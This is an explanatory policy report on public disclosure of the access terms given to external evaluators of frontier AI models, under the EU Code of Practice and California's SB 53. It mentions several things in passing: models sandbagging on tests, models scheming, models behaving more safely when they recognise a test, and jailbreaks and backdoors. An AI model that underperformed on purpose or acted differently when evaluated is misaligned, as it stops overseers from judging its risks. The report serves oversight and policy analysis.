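# Public disclosure of who tested an AI model from outside, with what access and on what terms

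## What access terms are and why they change the meaning of a test result

External testing of an AI model means that an organisation outside the company that developed it examines the model or the safety evidence about it. Such testing mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which might help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers test these models themselves, but they also have a product to launch, and outsiders bring other methods and have less of a stake in the result. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). An organisation that does this work is called an external evaluator, or often a "third-party evaluator" in laws and company documents. The access terms of a test are the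 conditions the evaluator works under: which version of the model it receives, what information it is given, how long it has, and what it may publish afterwards.

### Who the evaluators are and who sets their terms

The field of outside testers is small and includes non-profits, companies and government bodies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists testers including METR, a non-profit that measures how much substantial work a model can do on its own; Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of goals its developer did not intend; and Irregular, a cybersecurity firm. The UK government's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with developers.

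Hurel and her co-authors describe four kinds of test. Dangerous capability assessments examine whether a model could enable large-scale harm, for instance by automating a cyberattack. Propensity assessments examine what a model is inclined to do, such as deceive its user or sabotage a task. In safeguard testing, evaluators try to break through the model's refusals and filters. Human uplift evaluations measure how far the model helps a malicious person with a real task. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also includes outside assessments that simply lend a developer expertise or capacity it lacks, which are less of a check on the developer. The British institute, UK AISI, describes an independent evaluation as a "snapshot" and considers the science too young to support confident assurances that a system is safe.

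The developer sets the terms because an unreleased model runs on machines it controls, and no outsider can query the model until the developer gives them an account. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan pointed out that companies give this access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He attributed short testing windows and limited access to that dependence. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for granting access and describe access decisions as "ad hoc". In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions persisted about the field's independence.

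### The parts of access terms

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access terms into access to the model, information about the model, and time. Its taxonomy treats the evaluator's staffing as fixed and leaves out publication, so a full account also needs to cover staff and computing support, and publication terms.

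Evaluators get different levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, the evaluator gets no access before release and tests the commercial product like any customer. Filters and trained refusals then hide what the model could do, and usage limits can keep the sample too small for reliable statistics. Black-box access before release lets the evaluator send prompts and read the answers without seeing inside the model. The extent of this access varies. OpenAI has given biology and cybersecurity testers versions of its models with and without safety mitigations. It has also shown several other organisations the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which developers often hide from ordinary users. An evaluator who reads it can catch sandbagging (a model's deliberate underperformance on a test) that the answers alone would not reveal.

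Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. The evaluator might see log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text, or train the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and alter the model's internal states. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried this on a closed model. Apollo Research (2026), which has a stake in the matter as an evaluator, argues that evaluators now need such access because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave more safely in the test.

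The version of the model that evaluators test matters as well as the depth of their access. Evaluators often receive a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training, and the developer may keep changing the model during the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues warn that the tested version can end up too different from the released one.

How well an evaluator can interpret a test result depends on what the developer discloses. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, it may be unable to, or a line in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may prevent it from answering. An evaluator who hasn't seen the system prompt may be unable to tell which. The taxonomy covers four kinds of information (training data, deployment settings, the developer's own evaluations and its safety mitigations) and grades the disclosure of each from minimal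 to comprehensive. For the developer's own evaluations, the scale runs from a yes-or-no assurance to full reports and transcripts. OpenAI once gave METR the minimal level, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

Time is the easiest access term to state and often the scarcest. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues judge that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build the software a model needs to work through a long task, or rerun tests that failed. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days where they used to get weeks.

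How much a team can test in a week also depends on its size and its query limit. Axios found that some researchers shared a single rate-limited connection with other testers and hit their usage caps before they could run a large evaluation. Money can limit testing too. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation firm EquiStamp, said that a responsible "hard mode" version of one cybersecurity benchmark would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, as direct payment or subsidised use of its models, though some decline it. The company states that no payment depends on the result.

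Publication terms determine what the evaluator may publish and who may review, redact or block it. They are usually based on a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing specified information. OpenAI's assessors sign one, and in November 2025 the company published excerpts from its contracts. Under one excerpt, an evaluator may use its work in academic publications only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. OpenAI says the review is for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version still unreleased on the planned publication date, including checkpoints that are never released. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality obligations expire after two years, except those covering trade secrets. The definition of confidential information also covers "the terms and conditions of this Agreement",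 so an evaluator bound by that wording needs OpenAI's permission to tell the public what it signed.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems that assessors find before they publish them. A contract may also allow a silent exit, which lets a developer leave an assessment before publication without any public notice. The corresponding safeguard on the evaluator's side is a redaction statement, a public note on whether the developer removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it.

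These parts interact. Extra documents are of little use to an evaluator with four days to read them. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short test, because they give a steadier estimate from fewer samples. Other limits are harder to make up for. A backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, is very hard to find by prompting alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. So a statement that mentions only one part ("the evaluator had grey-box access") can badly mislead a reader. Charnock and colleagues group the parts into three access levels, matched to the wording of the EU's Code of Practice, and AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations, sets minimum operating conditions. Some arrangements change several parts at once. An embedded evaluator, for example, works inside the developer with access close to that of an employee. OpenAI announced a first group of four organisations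 in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### What a clean result is worth

A false negative occurs when testers miss a dangerous ability that a model has. Some made-up numbers show how this possibility affects what a reader can conclude. Suppose that before any outside test there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and that the test never gives a false alarm. One evaluator has several weeks, access to the chain of thought and a version of the model without refusals, and would find the ability 90% of the time if it were there. Another has a few days with the public interface and would find it 40% of the time. Both report that they found nothing.

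Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the dangerous ability. The well-equipped evaluator catches 90 of them, so 910 models get a clean result and 10 of those, or about 1.1%, have the ability. The evaluator with the public interface catches 40, so 960 models get a clean result and 60 of those, or about 6.3%, have the ability. In general, if the prior probability is *p* and the test detects the ability with probability *d* when it is present, the probability that a model with a clean result has the ability is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

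The remaining risk is nearly six times as high after the weaker test, yet both evaluators could report in the same words that they found no evidence of the ability. A reader who does not know the access terms cannot tell which figure applies. If they thought the two set-ups equally likely, they would estimate the risk at about 3.7%, which is wrong for both.

Access terms matter less when a test finds a problem. If false alarms never happen, one detection settles the question however poor the access was, so omitting the terms does the most harm when a test finds nothing. Real tests do give false alarms, and Charnock and colleagues expect more time and context to reduce those as well. The arithmetic also assumes that the evaluator tested the model the developer later released. Even a full list of access terms would not give the reader a detection rate, since there is no way to convert "six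 days, with chain of thought" into 40% or 60%. But the list would let a reader see that one clean result deserves more weight than another, and that some deserve hardly any.

### That a test took place, what it found, and on what terms

Readers usually look for this information in the system card, also called a model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. A card that names an evaluator shows that a test took place, and a summary of the results shows what the evaluator found. To learn how the evaluator worked, readers need an access statement, which is a public passage by the evaluator or the developer that sets out the access terms of the test.

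Each of these disclosures can appear without the others, though people confuse them because they often sit in the same paragraph. A company's findings can stay private even when the public knows that testing took place. Holz wrote in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, that results from evaluations of pre-release models remain largely inaccessible outside the companies that build them. Terms can also become public without being tied to a particular test. OpenAI calls its published contract excerpts "illustrative", and they do not show which evaluator accepted which clause for which model.

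Even a fairly detailed disclosure can omit the publication terms. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, its tools and testing software, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. Most of these details would help a reader judge how thoroughly the evaluator tested the system, but the list doesn't include who could review the text or block its publication.

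Disclosures also go to different audiences. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice send a safety and security report, called the Model Report, to the EU AI Office, while California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model. A regulator may therefore see the terms of a test when the public cannot.

### The reasons for secrecy

The fullest account of why developers hold back is the one Hurel and colleagues wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It draws on three workshops in late 2025 and the views of 39 experts. Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project.

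The first concern about outside access is that it could expose trade secrets. A model's architecture, training data and training methods represent years of investment, and a competitor who learned them could build a similar model. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), lists trade secrets and controls against misuse among the things that outside access can jeopardise.

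The RUSI report is mainly about security. It sets types of access against types of risk in a matrix and rates most combinations low, medium or high. Permission to read a model's internals is rated high for theft of the model. Permission to alter them is the most dangerous access overall, since an intruder could remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. Even ordinary querying is rated high for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Evaluation results are also sensitive, because they can show an attacker where the defences are weak. The report's closest real case dates from February 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The report calls its ratings indicative, describes some of the threats as hypothetical, and notes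 that its examples do not necessarily come from third-party evaluations. The matrix therefore gives a reasoned account of what could go wrong, but it cannot show how often evaluators have leaked anything.

Another reason is that news of an evaluator starting work on an unreleased model reveals to competitors that the model exists and perhaps that a launch is near. Evaluators have secrets too. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) give the example of held-out test sets, which are questions that an evaluator keeps private so that the test stays valid. If a developer trained a model on those questions, a high score would prove very little.

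Nearly all of these are reasons to protect weights, training methods, working jailbreaks and unpublished questions. They apply much less to the access terms. Once a model is on sale, a competitor gains little from learning that an evaluator had six days with it, or that the developer could remove passages from the report. Some terms are more sensitive, since a public note that a named evaluator has write access to a model's internals would help a thief choose a target, but that only justifies delaying disclosure or leaving out a detail. The controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend include expiring credentials, secure computing environments, logs of each session and prompt notice of incidents. None of these controls requires keeping the terms of an assessment from the public.

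## The EU Code of Practice: what the regulator is told and what the public sees

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. These companies must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but the Act doesn't specify how. To fill in the detail, the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which it published on 10 July 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains the rules on outside testing. A company that signs the Code must give the Commission's AI Office a fairly full account of how outsiders tested its model, but it has to tell the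 public much less.

### Legal standing, signatories and enforcement

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can instead show in some other way that it complies with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the main incentive to sign as a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. The Code's own wording is weaker. Its opening objectives describe it as a guide for demonstrating compliance and add that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can still find against a signatory.

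The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs said they had written the text for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to adjust the threshold.

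By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but the Code's specific measures do not bind it. CSET expects the Code to indicate how much rigour the AI Office will want from companies that choose their own way to comply.

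The Act's duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but regulators could not enforce them until 2026 (Satariano, 2025, *European Union Unveils Rules for Powerful A.I. Systems*). The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. For the first year, a signatory that gave its evaluators poor access or reported carelessly on them risked damage to its reputation but not a fine.

### When outsiders must test a model

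Appendix 3.5 requires a signatory to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, in addition to running its own evaluations, as part of the full risk assessment that precedes the model's release in the EU. This duty can apply again later if a major change to the model or a serious incident requires a new assessment, although the signatory may reuse any earlier work that is still valid.

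One of the two exemptions covers a "similarly safe or safer model". To use it, the signatory picks a reference model whose risks it has no reason to think unacceptable and whose design and abilities it knows well, which in practice usually means one of its own. It must then show that it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and that no known difference in design or safeguards would materially raise the risk. The signatory may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

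A developer's new flagship should rarely qualify for the exemption, since it normally outscores everything the developer has sold before. Smaller and cheaper versions are more likely to qualify. One weakness of the exemption is that any model already on the market when the chapter came out can serve as the reference if it meets the other conditions, even if no outsider ever tested it. A later model could then skip external evaluation because it is similar to a model that was never externally evaluated.

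The other exemption applies when the signatory looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must have started the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It may then proceed without them if it allows for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The chapter doesn't specify how large that allowance must be.

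How often signatories can use this exemption depends on who counts as qualified. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect any confidential information they receive. They must also be financially and operationally independent of the developer. At a workshop in July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. A strict system would raise the standard of outside testing but reduce the number of eligible evaluators, making it easier for a developer to report that it found none. The European Commission's account of the workshop, in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, does not address whether anyone should disclose access terms.

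### Access, information and time

External evaluators are entitled to the kinds of resources listed in Appendix 3.4, as are the developer's own testing teams. They should get "adequate" access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal states, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safety measures. They should also get relevant information, such as the system prompt, training data and past test results. They need enough computing power and engineering support to rerun tests and fix faults that make the model look weaker than it is. If an external evaluator gives an assurance that it has enough staff, the developer may rely on it.

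Much of this list depends on the word "appropriate". The chapter's glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods beyond the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues, who published a taxonomy of access terms in January 2026, point out that the Code does not explain what appropriate access means in practice. They propose three access levels and match each to one of the phrases in that definition.

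| Level | Access to the model | Information | Matching phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "more innovative" | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

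The levels are the paper's own reading and have no official status. If the AI Office accepted them, AL2 would probably become the usual minimum for a new frontier model. The chapter's first recital says that appropriate measures will often need to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. AL1 would then apply mainly to low-risk models and minor updates, many of which could claim the similar-model exemption and need no external evaluator.

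The standard depends on what developers already do, because the glossary defines best practice as whatever the providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. If every leading developer settled on a week of black-box testing, a signatory could argue that this was best practice. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the standards behind their levels may change over time.

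The Code is more specific about time. Evaluation teams need long enough to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results, and Appendix 3.4 gives "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods. The possible time frames in Charnock and colleagues' survey range from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days, so the Code's norm is close to the most generous arrangement in the paper. The outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were far shorter than that, although Anthropic had by then committed to signing the Code.

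The 20-day figure is weaker than it looks because it is an example, and a developer can argue that a familiar test needs less time. It also covers the whole evaluation, including design and analysis, so a developer could count 20 business days even if the evaluator spent two weeks preparing, one week with the model and one week writing up.

### The industry objection and the final text

The Code's duty to bring in outside testers dates from its first draft. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the provision, under which signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, for instance by the AI Office and third-party evaluators. The second draft followed on 19 December 2024. The same day, the technology trade association CCIA objected in *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024) that EU lawmakers had already rejected mandatory third-party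 assessment when they negotiated the Act.

A more detailed objection is in the German parliament's public lobbying register. The two-page paper *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* does not name its author, but the register entry names Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH. The company sent the paper to the economics ministry in Berlin on 10 February 2025 (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025).

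Microsoft objected to a duty to give external evaluators, on request, sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access to models. It argued that this went far beyond existing norms, under which developers admit selected assessors with strict guidelines and security and confidentiality restrictions. It said the Code should instead recognise several ways of using outsiders after release, including external research and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws).

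The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) kept the duty, requiring signatories to obtain independent external assessments before release unless they could deem the model sufficiently safe. Microsoft's April reply, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the drafters to make external assessment optional. It cited recital 114 of the Act, which it read as letting providers choose between internal and external testing. It also argued that few experts can assess these risks, that the science is young, and that nobody has established what makes an external test valid. Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage external assessment only if a model posed additional risks, its developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and the developer could find qualified assessors. It also wanted the text to stop emphasising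 grey-box and white-box access.

Two of those conditions resemble the final exemptions for similar models and for failed searches. The most important difference is that the final text omits the condition about the developer's own expertise. A company with a large and skilled safety team still needs outsiders, because the Code treats independence as valuable in itself. Microsoft did not get what it wanted on resources either, since the final text keeps both computing budgets and engineering support and now suggests a number of days. The final wording on access is softer. "Non-restrictive" has become "adequate", the deeper forms of access apply "as appropriate", and developers must weigh the security risks of granting them. It is impossible to tell from the texts how much of this was due to Microsoft, since the drafters received 336 submissions on the second draft alone and the third draft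 already contained an exemption for safe models.

The legal objection has some force, but less against a voluntary code than against a statute, because a company that prefers to rely on its own tests can decline to sign. Declining may have more drawbacks than it appears to if the AI Office uses the Code to judge companies that don't sign too, as CSET expects. The European think tank interface called mandatory outside assessment arguably the most contentious measure of the drafting process, but defended it as essential to protecting European citizens and good for European innovation. Microsoft itself was among the companies that had committed to signing by the end of July 2025.

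### What the AI Office learns

A signatory must write a Model Report for each model it places on the EU market. The report must include most of what an outside reader would ask about external evaluators.

Measure 7.3 is the closest the Code comes to an access statement. The signatory must describe "the access and other resources" that it gave both to its own testers and to the external evaluators. Appendix 3.5 groups access, information and time with "other resources", so the description presumably covers all of them. Alternatively, the signatory can arrange for the evaluators to send these details directly to the AI Office when it submits the report. The regulator then gets an account from the people who did the work, but the signatory chooses which route to use.

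The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included evaluators' reports in its list of report contents, but not a description of the evaluators' access. A developer that follows Measure 7.3 now has to describe what it provided. This addition is important because an evaluator can report finding nothing dangerous without revealing that the developer refused to share the system prompt.

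The same measure requires the signatory to provide all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, along with the methods of testing and scoring. The signatory must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. The AI Office can use these samples to check some of the interpretation itself, such as whether the model failed a task or refused it.

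Under Measure 7.4, the signatory must include any available reports from its external evaluators and explain its choice of evaluator by reference to the qualification criteria. If it used no external evaluator, it must justify its reliance on one of the exemptions. Under Measure 7.2, it must also describe whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision to release the model, so a developer that released a model despite an evaluator's warning would have to account for that to the regulator.

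The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions except where national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can instead send an interim report at launch and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report covers the reasons for release, including any influence the evaluators had, but it need not describe their access or include their reports. The AI Office might therefore not learn until three weeks after launch that an evaluator had only four days with the model. The signatory must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

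These requirements omit publication terms. Measure 7.3 covers what evaluators received to do the test, but no measure requires a signatory to tell the AI Office who could review or block the evaluator's text. The AI Office could ask for this information, but it is not a standard part of the report.

### Who controls publication

The chapter mentions evaluators' freedom to publish in two places and gives the stronger protection to those who test a model after its release.

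For evaluators who work before release, the relevant text is a qualification in Measure 7.4, under which signatories must supply evaluators' reports only as far as this respects existing confidentiality obligations and lets the evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings". In context, the quoted phrase limits what the developer does with the report rather than giving the evaluator a right to publish. It stops a developer from releasing an evaluator's work against the evaluator's wishes, or from using it in ways the evaluator has not accepted. It doesn't clearly stop a developer from requiring, by contract, its approval before the evaluator publishes anything. OpenAI's requirement of written approval is hard to reconcile with evaluators' control over publication, but the measure does not expressly forbid it. The reference to existing confidentiality obligations makes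 it even harder to read the measure as forbidding such a requirement, because those obligations include NDAs that the developer drafted.

The definition of independence requires an evaluator to be free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions and making recommendations. An evaluator could meet that definition and still have no right to tell anyone outside the company and the AI Office about a damning conclusion. The chapter also has no rule on redaction statements or silent exits.

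After release, Measure 3.5 applies (not to be confused with Appendix 3.5, which covers testing before release). Unless the similar-model exemption applies, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who publish findings, if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data and keeping to the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the developer cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

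The signatory must publish the disclosure procedure and the criteria by which it selects these evaluators. Outsiders can therefore look up an important part of the publication terms for tests after release. The chapter creates no equivalent requirement for tests before release, which can still affect whether and how a developer launches a model.

### What the signatory must publish

Measure 10.2 governs the publication of a summarised version of the Model Report. A signatory can work through it in the following order.

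Under the Code, a developer need not publish a summary if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for the risks concerned. The same exemption removes the requirement for external evaluators. The AI Office still receives a justification, but the public may never learn that the developer claimed an exemption.

For any other model, the signatory must publish "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The measure does not specify who decides what is necessary, so the developer makes the first judgement. It also sets no deadline for publication, whereas the rules for sending the report to the AI Office do set one.

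If a summary is necessary, it must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security measures. The signatory can remove material to keep those measures effective and to protect sensitive commercial information. The summary need not include the access terms, the evaluators' names, their reports, the reasons for choosing them, or the fact that the developer looked for evaluators and found none.

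Suppose a signatory gives an evaluator six days of black-box access and withholds the system prompt, and the evaluator finds no dangerous ability. The Model Report has to describe the access, so the AI Office can discount the result or object to the terms. The public summary could say that external experts tested the model and found no serious concerns, or it could leave the experts out, and either version could satisfy the measure.

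The chapter's wording better supports the reading that signatories don't have to publish the access terms of external tests. The drafters listed the minimum contents of the summary and left those terms out, and the AI Office already has the terms and can do the assessing. A developer's lawyers would probably prefer this reading. A reader could still argue for more disclosure. Under the recitals, signatories are to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Other researchers, and companies that build products on a model, need the access terms to weigh an external test, so publishing them could be considered "necessary to assess" the risk.

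Earlier drafts favoured more public disclosure. The second draft referred to a public version of the Model Report from which a signatory could redact information, for example when disclosure would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to any societal benefit". In the final text, a summary replaces the redacted report, and a signatory can remove sensitive commercial information without weighing this against the benefit to society. The third draft had already limited publication to what was necessary, but it described the material as information relevant to "the public understanding of systemic risks", a phrase that is not in the final text. Soon after the final text was published, CSET argued that such limited disclosure significantly reduces public scrutiny of developers' safety practices.

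The public cannot count on the AI Office to publish what signatories do not, because the Act's confidentiality rule, Article 78, covers the information they send. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires developers to report on third-party evaluators in a document they must publish. Signatories to the Code may disclose more than it requires. Measure 7.7 even allows them to send the Model Report to the AI Office through a publicly accessible link, which would let the public read the description of the evaluators' access at the same time as the regulator.

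## California's SB 53: reporting how far third-party evaluators were involved

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish information about outside testing each time they release a frontier model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Its main publication duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). The clause on evaluators is eight words long and replaced a much more demanding passage in an earlier draft.

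### The clause and who it binds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and any other steps the developer took to follow its safety framework.

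A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a transparency report too, but theirs covers only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, so it can omit whether third-party evaluators were involved.

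The duty applies when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer can have a model tested by outsiders months before launch without publishing anything about the test until launch day. A developer that only uses a model internally does not have to publish a transparency report on it. A large developer must send summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but these summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

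The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The evaluator clause follows two items about assessments of these risks, so the natural reading is that it covers only outsiders who worked on those assessments. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), which reviewed the final text, reads it this way. A developer could therefore probably omit an outside test for political bias.

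Developers can comply with the Act by publishing the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". The Act sets no heading or format for the passage on evaluators, so a reader may have to search a long system card for it. It encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures.

The Act also does not require anyone to hire an outside evaluator. A developer that used none could comply by saying so, which is still more than the EU Code requires a company to tell the public.

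### The separate duty in the safety framework

Large frontier developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including the developer's approach to using third parties to assess these risks and check whether its safeguards work. The framework describes the company's general policy, while the transparency report covers what happened with a particular model. A framework might state that outsiders test every model above a certain level of hacking ability. Readers could then check the transparency report for the next such model to see whether the company had done so.

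The Act makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework. If a company wrote that every evaluator would get at least 20 business days and could publish without approval, it would have to keep those terms or risk a penalty, and the public would know the terms in advance. But the same rule gives a cautious company a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is hard to break. A company can also revise its framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

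### How the access terms dropped out of the bill

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire independent auditors. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts to propose a different approach. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it summed up as "trust but verify".

The experts argued for outside assessment because a company can disclose only what it knows, and they thought developers alone could not fully understand the risks of so new a technology. Thousands of outsiders are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs. They come from more varied backgrounds, so they may notice different problems, and they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

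The last of these advantages depends on who counts as a third party. The experts distinguished third parties from "second-party contractors", whom a developer hires to assess its model. Many organisations that test unreleased models work under contract, so they may not be third parties by this classification. SB 53 does not define "third-party evaluator", so developers can use the term for a firm they pay.

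An earlier version of the bill dealt with this problem. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed the text of 8 July 2025, which would have required a developer to disclose "the time and extent of predeployment access" it gave to third parties, whether they were independent, and any constraints it had placed on the assessment or on what they could tell the public or government officials. Readers would have learned most of the access terms, including the publication terms, which the EU's Model Report omits. The main gap was that the text did not separately mention the version of the model.

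The committee went further and added an annual audit, starting in 2030. An independent auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed its safety protocol (the earlier name for the framework) and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine compliance. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It chose 2030 because the auditing field was still small and commenters doubted that it had enough qualified firms.

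Unlike an external evaluation, such an audit would have examined the company's conduct, not the model. It could still have helped verify what a developer wrote about its evaluators, because the auditor would have had access to all the material behind the published documents. But the public would have seen little of the result, because the auditor's summary was to go to the Attorney General, who would have published only anonymised, aggregated information.

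Both the audit and the detailed disclosures were gone from the text of 5 September.

| Subject | Bill in July 2025 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' access before release | Disclose its time and extent | Summarise the "extent" of evaluators' involvement |
| Evaluators' independence | Disclose whether they were independent | No specific duty |
| Limits on the test and on what evaluators may reveal | Disclose their nature | No specific duty |
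| Evaluators who report dangers or violations to the Attorney General | Contracts may not prevent it | No protection in the Act |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $10 million | $1 million |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that these and other changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". A San Francisco news outlet likewise reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). The committee listed the loss of the audit first. It did not separately explain the removal of the evaluators' terms, which appears to fall under the phrase "simplifying disclosure requirements".

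In a joint letter quoted in a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025), the state's Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA thanked the bill's author for the move to summaries but remained opposed unless the legislature amended the bill further. CCIA is the trade association that had also opposed mandatory outside testing in the EU.

### Testing the clause on three sentences

Suppose a large developer gives a hypothetical firm, Example Labs, five business days with a nearly finished model, and the firm tests only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer could report this in several ways.

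The shortest disclosure would be "External experts tested the model." This is probably not enough, because it omits the extent of their involvement, such as whether they looked at one danger or all of them. Under the Act, courts must also interpret its provisions liberally in light of its purposes, and the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings.

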